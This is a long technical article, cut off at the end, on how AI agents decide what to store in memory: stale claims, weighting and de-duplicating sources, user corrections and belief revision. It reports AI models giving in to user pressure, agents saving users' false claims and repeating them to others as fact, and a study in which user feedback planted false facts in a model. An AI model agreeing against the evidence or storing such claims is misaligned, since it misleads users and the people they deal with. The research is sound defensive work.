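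The gate therefore also needs the event date, the time the claim is about. With it, the gate can record Pochettino as coach in 2021 and Luis Enrique as coach from July 2023. The 2019 page gives no event date, so the gate can only record that Tuchel was apparently coach when the page was written. If a website copied that page in 2026 without its original date, the gate would get both dates wrong. A stored history showing that Tuchel left in 2020 could still expose the error, but the gate would have to allow for coaches who return.

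How often a kind of fact changes affects how suspicious a contradiction is. If a post changes hands at an average rate of λ times a year, the chance that it has changed at least once after t years is roughly

c = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose coaches change every two years on average, so λ is 0.5, and the stored entry is three years old. Then c is 78%. Suppose also that a source is wrong 5% of the time and that its errors always name someone other than the stored holder. If e is the source's error rate, the chance that a contradicting claim is true is

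c(1 − e) / [c(1 − e) + e]

A claim from this source that contradicts the stored coach would be true 94% of the time. For a fact with a 1% chance of having changed, such as a club's home city, a contradicting claim from the same source would be true only 16% of the time. A single contradiction threshold for both kinds of fact would therefore be too strict for one or too loose for the other. A system can also use the same estimate to decide when to recheck an entry, including a user's passing remark about where they are staying.

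The last requirement is an option to add a dated entry instead of overwriting the old one. The table shows the results of testing each requirement on the four claims, assuming Galtier's entry dates from July 2022.

| Claim | Publication date | Event date | Rate of change | Dated entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luis Enrique since July 2023 | Newer, so accepted | Newer, so accepted | A change is likely | Becomes current and ends Galtier's entry |
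| Tuchel, from a 2019 page | Older, so rejected | Not stated | Doesn't identify the claim as stale | Joins the history for 2019 |
| Bilić, from a 2026 article | Newer, so wrongly accepted | Newer, so wrongly accepted | Makes the false change look likely | Stored wrongly, but earlier entries survive |
| Pochettino in 2021, from a 2026 article | Newer, so wrongly replaces Galtier | Older, so left out of the current answer | Doesn't identify the period | Joins the history for 2021 |

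Adding dated entries makes mistakes easier to reverse, but the system can still retrieve the old claims. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that the system should select entries by date before passing them to the model, and state when each one stopped applying. In *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), dated evidence raised accuracy on questions about time by 12.8 to 25.1 points across four models, which provides some direct support for keeping dates with stored claims. Adding a mechanism for choosing between versions of a fact brought no clear overall gain over dates alone.

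Date checks can't catch the Bilić article because it is recent, describes a recent event, and concerns a post whose holder changes often. The gate has to defer the claim until it has evidence about the source, such as whether the club has announced the appointment or whether every report of it traces back to the same article.

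## Weighing sources and discounting copies

The article naming Slaven Bilić as PSG's coach passed every date check, so a gate could stop it only by checking who had reported the appointment. The gate can weight each source by how often it has been right, and store a claim only if the combined weight of its sources is high enough. It must also avoid counting a copied report as independent confirmation.

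### Combining several reports

Take a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. If a source is right with probability a, its support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a/(1 − a), and its denial divides them by the same amount. When several independent sources support the claim,

odds = a₁/(1 − a₁) × a₂/(1 − a₂) × a₃/(1 − a₃) …

A source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. Starting from even odds, three independent sources of this kind give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If the second and third copied the first, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. A gate with a 95% threshold would therefore store the claim if it counted the copies as independent sources and reject it otherwise.

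If the claim wasn't equally likely to be true or false at the start, the gate multiplies the result by the initial odds. The club's home city had a 1% chance of having changed, so three such reports of a move raise the probability to only 39%.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two independent sources are each right 80% of the time. When they agree, they are right 99.9% of the time if there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, but 94% of the time if the claim is yes-or-no. Mistaking a copy for an independent source therefore causes more overconfidence when there are many possible wrong answers.

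Many sources copy only part of their material. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives such a source a fraction of a vote. For each source already counted, the new source's vote is multiplied by 1 − cP, where P is the probability that one of the two copied the other and c is the share of its answers that a copier copies. If P is 40% for every pair and c is 80%, three sources count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes. If the three sources are each right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no claim, the probability that their answer is correct is about 95%.

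### Estimating accuracy and truth together

The accuracy of a gate's sources is rarely known. Truth discovery, a line of research on conflicting databases, estimates the accuracy of sources and the truth of their claims at the same time. Even data that seems reliable can need this. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) found many inconsistencies in stock and flight data from websites, and quite low accuracy in some sources, although they had expected the data to be fairly clean.

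Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava illustrate the problem with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only source A is right about all of them. D and E copied from C and introduced some errors of their own.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| B | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
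| C | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| D | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| E | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. The researchers' method begins by assuming that every source is 80% accurate, then repeats three steps until the estimates settle:

1. Estimate the probability that each pair of sources is linked by copying.
2. Add up the weights behind each answer, reducing the weight of likely copies.
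3. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability that its answers are true.

The answer for Carey's employer was the last to become correct, in the fourth round. By the end, the method estimated A's accuracy at 97%, B's at 61%, C's and D's at 40%, and E's at 21%.

Shared mistakes are the main evidence of copying. Two accurate sources will agree on many true answers even if neither copies the other, but they are unlikely to independently choose the same false answer out of many. Typical settings assume that sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and copiers copy 80% of their data. Each shared true answer then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5. If the initial chance of copying is 20%, and two sources share ten true answers and disagree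 on two others, the chance falls to about 6%. Adding one shared false answer would raise it to 96%.

The researchers tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, and checked the author lists it chose for 100 books against the covers. Majority voting was right for 71% of the books. Weighting sources by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, discounting copies alone to 83%, and doing both to 87%.

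### Where the circular estimate goes wrong

The method evaluates sources using its estimate of the truth, which in turn depends on those sources. If it ignores copying in the first round, a source with many copies can outvote the others on every question. The method then counts that source's errors as true answers, so they no longer serve as evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues therefore look for copying from the first round.

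Weighting sources by accuracy can make the effect of copying worse. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, accuracy weighting without copy detection did worse than a plain majority vote. Copy detection also failed in an extreme case where the independent sources were wrong 90% of the time and rarely agreed. The copied answers then had a slight lead, which raised the copiers' accuracy ratings, and their answers gradually came to dominate. The full method may also switch back and forth between answers without settling on one.

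Another weakness is the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely. Outdated answers and popular misconceptions are much more common than other errors, so two independent sources can easily share one. The researchers propose a correction. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) also points out that copying leaves little evidence when the original is good, because the copies then contain few mistakes.

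These methods need many sources that answer many of the same questions, but a personal assistant may have only two reports of an event. Some systems avoid the circular reasoning by using other evidence. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025), for example, updates each source's score from user feedback, which helps only if the users are right.

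### Fixed weights and models' own preferences

Developers can also set the weights by hand, but the benefit so far looks modest. *CALM* (2026), a memory system for agents, worked best with a different weight for each type of source but was still effective with equal weights. Its designers attribute most of the improvement to other parts of the system. In a preliminary test, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers, which raised its score only from 85.03 to 85.19. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that hand-set ratings made some searches worse.

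Letting a language model weigh sources is risky because models respond strongly to repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, with each table attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. But when the same table from one social media user appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, and the preference shifted by 30 points on average.

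When two users each supplied a copy of the table, the shift was similar, at 34 points. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect. A simpler precaution is to have software group copies before the model sees them.

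### Agents that repeat what they have read

Copying is especially common when several agents share a memory, because one agent can repeat a claim that another stored, and the repetition can look like independent confirmation. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this memory correlation bias in *Beyond Memory Majority*. Their system uses recorded origins and a trained model to estimate how many independent sources a set of retrieved memories came from.

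In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) applied the same idea before storage. Their gate groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier step. It then looks for counterevidence and stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. They tested several gates on 120 candidate memories from their own project's records. People had labelled each memory as safe or unsafe to store.

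| Gate | Unsafe share of stored claims | Coverage | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and scope checks | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| Grouping of related observations | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Review of everything not independent | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |

The elaborate gate was no safer than sending every claim without independent support to a person, and it stored about half as many good claims. Its 3.2% came from one unsafe claim out of 31, and the figure rose to 11.1% on data set aside for testing. The researchers then examined 133 important candidates from other coding agents and judged none of them safe to store automatically. Many were routine test output, lists of files or notes that applied only to one task.

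### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. In its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents share a memory for six rounds. In each round, the agents read the shared memory and any documents they have received, then propose claims for a gate to judge. Another copy of the model, called the consumer, then answers a question using only that memory. The documents are fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true and which documents are copies.

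They ran eight gates in 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. One gate stored nothing. Three required independent support, including versions of the methods by Dong and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues. These three made the same decisions as each other with every model except Claude. The table gives the range across the four models and includes one of these gates to represent all three.

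| Gate | False-accept rate | Coverage | Consumer gave the false answer | Consumer gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Authoritative source type | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

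With every model, the gate that required two independent sources accepted false claims at more than twice the rate of true ones, so falsehoods made up a larger share of its store than of the claims it received. Part of this comes from the mix of scenarios, which included more disguised copies of falsehoods than independent confirmations of truths. But in the 60 basic scenarios the gate stored nothing, even though some included independent confirmation. It judged each claim by the sources that the claim cited, so it probably missed confirmation that reached a different agent.

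When the memory held one false belief and no true competitor, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99% of 553 tests. The consumer therefore offered almost no protection once the gate had failed. However, the prompt described the memory as "vetted beliefs" and told the consumer to use nothing else, so a model with other sources might behave differently. When a true belief was also present, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 46.

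Most copy detection failed when the copies were reworded. The three gates that required independent support rejected every word-for-word copy of a falsehood, but when the copy used different words, the consumer gave the false answer in 65 to 72% of scenarios. Comparing the sources' meaning instead of their wording reduced this to 10% in a test with two of the models. An oracle with exact information about which documents were copies rejected all the copied falsehoods. It still stored 95% of the false claims that had a second, independent source, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

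The gate based on source type accepted recent claims from authoritative documents if nothing contradicted them. It rejected both kinds of copied falsehood when they were labeled "web text". But when the reworded copy was labeled as an official register, the consumer gave the false answer 70% of the time. The gate depended on accurate labels, much as the evidence route described earlier depended on an honest source.

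Li and colleagues also measured how much the agents repeated one another. With a gate that stored everything, the Claude agents proposed 8.3 claims per scenario when they could read the shared memory and 2.2 when they couldn't. The number of false claims stayed at about 0.5 per scenario, so the repetition added apparent agreement without adding many new falsehoods. They didn't test whether this agreement would make a gate that counts support more likely to accept false claims.

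A gate also can't rely on agents to report what they have reused, so the system needs its own record of what each agent read. Agents were instructed to name any shared belief behind a claim, but the Qwen agents named none for the 78 claims they proposed in the basic scenarios.

### The cost of trusting authority

A gate that trusts authoritative sources will store their mistakes. An official register that is right 95% of the time still contains errors, and copies on other sites can make those errors look well supported. A source's good record can also make a single mistake more credible. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, a source that was right about everything else needed only three partial copiers to establish a false answer against 25 other sources.

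Prominence is an even weaker guide than a record of accuracy. The ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most had an estimated accuracy of 75%, and a majority vote among them gave the right authors for only 58% of the books checked. *Data Fusion* (2015) also warns that authority measured by links between sites isn't directly related to accuracy. Yet all 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' study favoured higher-circulation newspapers and social media accounts with more followers.

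New findings from minor sources have the opposite problem, because they can take too long to be accepted. A source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no claim by only 1.5, so a claim that starts at even odds needs eight such independent sources to pass a 95% threshold. The first local report of a factory closure may have no second source for days. Deferring the claim is better than rejecting it, but the system will be out of date until larger outlets confirm the report, and they may do so only by copying it.

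A source's reliability also depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context, because lobbyists can capture institutions, and people from marginalised groups can be more credible than an institution about matters that affect them. A separate weight for each subject would be more accurate than one overall score, but it leaves less evidence for estimating each weight.

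On some topics, no source is authoritative. The source-type gate led to correct answers in 90% of scenarios in the two benchmark groups that had an authoritative document. In a third group, which had none, the gate stored nothing, so the consumer answered no questions correctly. The same problem arises with much of what a personal assistant stores, such as a user's project deadlines.

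## Learning from user corrections that are often wrong

A user's correction may be the only sign that a deadline the assistant has stored is wrong. But users also correct assistants about laws, medicines and historical dates, on which they have no special authority. If an assistant stores every correction, much of what it learns about the world could be false.

### How many corrections would be true

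Suppose, using invented rates, that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 90% right. Users challenge 60% of the wrong answers (60) and 10% of the right ones (90), so only 40% of the 150 challenges point to a real error. If users offer the right replacement for 80% of the wrong answers they challenge, 48 of their 150 corrections are true, or 32%.

The table changes only the model's accuracy and assumes that every challenge comes with a replacement answer.

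| Model accuracy | Challenges | Challenges that point to a real error | Corrections that are true | Accuracy if the system accepts them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 250 | 72% | 58% | 77.4% |
| 80% | 200 | 60% | 48% | 81.6% |
| 90% | 150 | 40% | 32% | 85.8% |
| 95% | 125 | 24% | 19% | 87.9% |
| 99% | 105 | 6% | 5% | 89.6% |

Users behave the same way in every row, but their corrections become less reliable as the model improves because there are fewer errors to correct. At these rates, accepting every correction helps only if the model is less than about 83% accurate.

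### What real users do

Real users may be worse than this at telling wrong answers from right ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether an assistant's positions in real conversations were correct. When the assistant disagreed with users, they pushed back on 23.8% of its wrong positions and 19.3% of its right ones. When it endorsed their view, the rates were 12.2% and 7.2%. At these rates, only 12 to 16% of challenges to a model that is right 90% of the time would point to a real error.

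This analysis was exploratory, and the result depends on the judge. When a second model relabelled 150 of the disagreements, users had disputed 27% of wrong positions and 14% of right ones, which would raise the share to about 18%. A language model playing the user was much more discriminating, disputing 49 to 58% of wrong positions and 16 to 21% of right ones. A learning method tested only on simulated users may therefore receive better corrections than it would in practice.

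There is little evidence on how the accuracy of user corrections varies by subject. In a sample of 50 responses, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found 12 that made factual claims, and 9 of those 12 contained errors, which users sometimes missed. An expert on Italian comics questioned the model until it made something up, while another user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

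A user's claim to know the subject may be weak evidence that their correction is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who said they were familiar with the topic were less likely to reach the right answer. But in *ChatBench* (2025), people who were more confident about a particular question were more often right when they answered it alone. Asking how sure the user is about the specific point may therefore be more useful than asking whether they know the field.

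Users sometimes challenge an answer without correcting it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) points out that people may dispute an answer's correctness, the grounds for it, or the speaker's right to give advice. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives the system no replacement answer to store.

### How agreement becomes a stored claim

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user against the evidence. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "persistent sycophancy" for cases where an agent saves the user's claim and relies on it in a later chat. In one example, a user insists that people should never discard belongings and should catalogue them all instead. The agent saves this as the user's preference. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

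Mao and colleagues tested 16 models in two open-source personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, with 1,600 tasks for each pairing of model and agent. In each task, the user makes a claim during a five-turn chat, then asks three neutral questions in a new chat. Only the agent's notes carry over between the two. Another model judges whether the later answers side with the claim, use it in their reasoning, treat it as fact or extend it beyond its scope. A run fails one of these four measures if any of the three answers fails it, and the failure rate is the average across the four.

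Hermes-Agent saved the claim in 20.0 to 72.8% of runs, depending on the model, and OpenClaw in 10.1 to 53.9%. The later chat failed 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap could reflect differences between tasks or models. But the gap was still 28.4 points when comparing runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when comparing runs with the same model and agent.

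Saving also changed the claims. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim more authoritatively than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact or a standing procedure. In 25.0%, the note omitted that the claim came from the user. What Hermes-Agent saved also depended on the user's wording. It saved 74% of claims that users presented as a written note to remember, but 23% of those they presented as opinions.

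Newer models failed much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. Across the newest models from four developers, it was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. Mao and colleagues emphasise that saving a claim now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4 instead of 1.6. However, it adds slightly fewer percentage points than before, 24.0 instead of 28.6.

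They then tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the failure rate before and after each one. The first three rows cover only later questions on the same subject as the claim, so their starting rates differ slightly from those in the last two.

| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 36.3% → 33.6% | 37.9% → 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3% → 30.3% | 37.9% → 31.6% |
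| Agent treats every note as unverified | 36.3% → 27.8% | 37.9% → 29.4% |
| Mild warning before the agent saves anything | 35.3% → 33.6% | 36.5% → 34.3% |
| Strong instruction not to save the claim | 35.3% → 29.3% | 36.5% → 29.9% |

The strong instruction worked about as well as two rounds of editing the notes afterwards, and it didn't require the user to notice the mistake. It reduced failures to roughly the rate in runs with no saved claim (30.0% for Hermes-Agent and 32.6% for OpenClaw), so most of this model's failures had nothing to do with memory.

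Saving fewer claims explains only part of the improvement. In Hermes-Agent, the instruction cut the save rate from 22.8% to 14.2%, which by itself should have lowered the failure rate by about 2 points, but it fell by 6. The instruction probably also made the agent word the remaining notes more carefully, since fewer of them overstated the claim. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how many useful preferences the instruction kept out of memory.

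### Memory systems that lose the assistant's reply

An assistant can correct a user's mistake and still store only the mistake. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which extract short statements from a chat and supply them to a model later. The researchers generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or a moral choice. They then asked five models a related question, giving them either the full chat or the extracted memories. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from an originally correct answer to the one the user's misconception favoured.

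| Input from the earlier chat | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Memory more than doubled the rate on factual questions, but the rate remained low. The effect was much larger on the moral questions, even though these came from a dataset that excluded controversial norms.

Much of the problem came from extraction. On the moral questions, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant criticised the user, which suggests that it preserved some of the criticism. When the researchers made Mem0 process the assistant's messages too, its rate fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the extracted statements with a summary of both sides reduced it to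 12.8%. Neither change harmed recall on a separate memory test. But processing the assistant's messages often made Mem0 record the misconception and its correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user, and the summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new.

Retractions worked well if they came early enough. When the simulated user accepted the assistant's criticism during the chat, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Mao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, probably because their users retracted the claim after the agent had saved it. A system that saves memories only after a conversation ends could take the user's final position into account.

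Stored beliefs can also help. With Mem0 and a supportive assistant, a correct belief fixed 37.8% of the science answers that models had originally got wrong, while a false belief spoiled 4.1% of those they had got right. At these rates, memory would improve accuracy if more than about 10% of the stored corrections were true, ignoring corrections that replace one error with another. On moral questions, the rates were 86.7% and 43.7%, so the threshold would be about a third. The models therefore used their own knowledge to reject many false scientific beliefs. Some of the fixes may have been luck, though, since a model can answer correctly the second time without help.

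### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Training a model to resist pressure from users can also make it ignore good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave in to pressure and how often they accepted good evidence. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. On average across four datasets, the models abandoned 17 to 74% of their right answers and corrected 54 to 64% of their wrong ones.

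The researchers then trained each model to keep its right answers. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became less willing to accept evidence in at least one of the two ways it was presented. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but accepted the reference note 53.7 points less often. Training models both to keep right answers and to accept evidence worked better, but failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations. The two behaviours relied on many of the same internal components, which may explain why they were hard to separate through training.

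The way a user's evidence is presented also affects whether models correct their mistakes. When Ma and colleagues introduced the same note with "I think" instead of calling it a reference, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected fell by 7 to 15 points. So if a user supplies a document, the system should probably send it to the write gate as a document, with its origin, and not as the user's opinion.

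Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, argues that part of the conflict arises because tests don't give models enough space to reason. Lee told small open models that their answer seemed wrong, without offering a reason or an alternative, and let them reply before answering again. With up to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on a general knowledge test and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A challenge improves accuracy when the model's original accuracy is below

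correction rate / (correction rate + abandonment rate)

For the longer replies, this is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%, and the model started at 66%. A stronger model has more right answers to lose, but it may also abandon them less often. On an easier test, Qwen3-4B started at 85.9%, abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and still gained 3.9 points.

These models had 8 billion parameters at most, and the questions were multiple-choice, so the gains may not carry over to open conversation with a larger model. Still, Lee's results suggest that a user's challenge can be useful even without evidence. The system can respond by reasoning through the question again and storing a correction only if the result passes the write gate.

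### Training on what users say next

Some methods skip the gate and learn from the user's next message directly. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a form of self-distillation. After the user replies, the system shows the model the same conversation again with that reply as a hint. It then compares the probability of each token in the original answer with and without the hint:

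training signal = log p(token, with the reply) − log p(token, without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more probable and tokens with a negative signal less probable. If a user asks for a yes-or-no answer and then complains that the model added an explanation, using the complaint as a hint lowers the probability of the explanation, so training discourages it. An unrelated user reply usually produces a signal close to zero.

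The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations selected for useful feedback. Its instruction-following score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on a knowledge test rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. When they used randomly selected conversations instead, instruction-following still improved slightly, but the knowledge score stayed about the same. The method also adapted quickly to simulated users. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new preference.

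That speed is useful for preferences but risky for facts. Suppose a user wrongly disputes a correct birth year, and the hint reduces the model's probability for that year from 90% to 10%. The signal is −2.2, so training pushes the model away from the truth. If the hint barely changes the probability, the signal is close to zero. The more easily a user persuades the model, the more strongly the method trains that sycophancy into its weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and they didn't test it on honest but false corrections.

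Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, limit how widely each part of a message applies. Their system, SLIFT, uses a frozen copy of the model to split the user's reply into separate points and sort them into three groups:

- A "Fix" is something every valid answer to the original request needs, such as a factual correction or a length limit the user had set.
- A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy with cooking.
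- A "Null" gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, as when the user makes an unrelated request.

SLIFT trains one adapter on Fixes to change the model's default behaviour. A second adapter learns from Specs when to revise a finished answer. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for plain self-distillation. With another model, using the same adapter for Fixes and Specs lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.1, which supports keeping them separate.

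But sorting feedback by scope doesn't establish whether it is true. A false factual correction can look like a Fix, which SLIFT applies most widely, and only the frozen model's judgement could then stop it. Real feedback was also harder to use than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant and specific, identified a problem, and suggested how to act on it. They found such feedback in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones.

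Another approach is to delay learning until the result of the task is known. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a customer-service agent an external memory that could be updated only after the conversation ended. The agent attempted 97 banking tasks four times each. After every attempt, it was told whether the final state of the database was correct, and in one version it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% when the agent was told only whether the final state was correct, and 17.0% with these corrections. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

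The version that saw only the verdict was sensibly restricted after a failure to recording what to avoid, without claiming to know the right action. The test doesn't show how well the method handles users' mistakes, because its verdicts and corrections were always right. In real use, the verdict might come from a customer, and customers sometimes thank an agent that has failed its task. The researchers ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

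### When the user is the authority

Users are the authority on their own preferences, so a model can accept a request for shorter answers without outside evidence. It does need outside evidence for a claim about the world, even if the user makes it in the same sentence as the request. The table applies this rule to four kinds of message. The rule is an inference from the results above, and none of these experiments tested all of it.

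| User's message | User's authority | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep your answers short" | Decisive | Store the preference and replace any earlier one |
| "My deadline has moved to November" | Usually good, but the user may have misread something | Store it as the user's report and confirm it before an important action |
| "That medicine is safe with alcohol" | Depends on the evidence | Send it to the write gate as a candidate claim |
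| "Are you sure?" | The message makes no claim | Check the answer again and store nothing from the message itself |

Some messages combine a preference with a claim. The user who wanted to keep every belonging was entitled to do so, and the agent could reasonably remember that preference. The agent erred when it advised someone else to keep everything too. Its note should therefore limit the preference to the user's own home and not present the underlying belief as a fact.

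Separating preferences from factual corrections matters even more when many people share the same weights. One user's taste can become everyone's default, and a common misconception can produce thousands of matching corrections that look like independent support. Users can also exploit this deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that one ordinary user's feedback could plant false facts in a model trained on it. Keeping preferences in a separate memory or adapter for each user would limit the spread of individual tastes. It wouldn't make factual corrections more accurate, so they would still need outside evidence before being used to train the shared weights.

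## What formal belief revision requires of an update

After a correction passes the write gate, the system still has to decide what else to change. If a deadline moves from June to November, a schedule built around June is wrong too. Philosophers and computer scientists study this problem as belief revision. The best-known theory, AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and is named after their initials. It sets conditions for changing beliefs rationally, but it doesn't offer a way to find out what is true.

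### The AGM theory

A belief set K contains everything an agent believes, including everything that follows logically from those beliefs. If Cn(S) stands for all the logical consequences of S, then K = Cn(K). AGM has three operations:

- Expansion adds a claim φ and removes nothing: K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}).
- Contraction, K ÷ φ, removes enough beliefs that φ no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ φ, adds φ and removes enough to avoid a contradiction.

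Revision amounts to contracting by the opposite claim, ¬φ, and then expanding by φ. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) lists six basic postulates for it:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ) | The result includes all its own consequences |
| Success | φ ∈ K ∗ φ | The agent believes the new claim |
| Inclusion | K ∗ φ ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {φ}) | The agent adds only what the old beliefs and the new claim imply together |
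| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then Cn(K ∪ {φ}) ⊆ K ∗ φ | If the new claim contradicts nothing, the agent keeps every old belief |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K ∗ φ | The agent doesn't end up with a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If Cn({φ}) = Cn({ψ}), then K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ | Two logically equivalent claims have the same effect |

Two supplementary postulates together require that, if ψ is consistent with K ∗ φ, revising by "φ and ψ" gives the same result as revising by φ and then adding ψ.

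An agent that forgot everything except the new claim whenever that claim contradicted its beliefs would still satisfy all eight postulates. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, likewise observe that the postulates don't seem to make an agent keep as much as possible in such cases.

### Choosing what to give up

Suppose a company's assistant believes that all staff in Building A report to Chen and that Ada works in Building A, which together imply that Ada reports to Chen. The assistant then accepts that she does not. It can restore consistency by dropping the rule, the belief about where Ada works, or both. The postulates permit any of these.

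To choose which beliefs to give up, AGM theorists use entrenchment, a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief. The agent discards the least entrenched beliefs until the new claim is consistent with the rest. It gives up Ada's location if that came from an old staff list and the rule came from a current organisation chart, but it gives up the rule if Ada's badge opened the door to Building A this morning.

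Even then, the assistant needn't lose the whole rule. A belief set also contains the rule's consequences, including "all staff in Building A other than Ada report to Chen", which can remain when the rule is removed. A belief base, a collection of statements without all their consequences, contains this weaker rule only if someone writes it down. Most external memories are belief bases, so they can lose more than they need to.

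The ranking of beliefs by how firmly they are held has to come from a source other than the beliefs themselves. *Belief Revision* (Friedman and Halpern, 2018) describes an agent that believes p and q, then learns that at least one of them is false. The agent should keep the one it holds more firmly, so two agents with the same beliefs but different rankings can reasonably reach different conclusions. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the ranking. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) suggests that the best criterion depends on the type of claim: recency for a preference, supporting evidence for a fact, and a confidence score for an inference.

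### Success and the write gate

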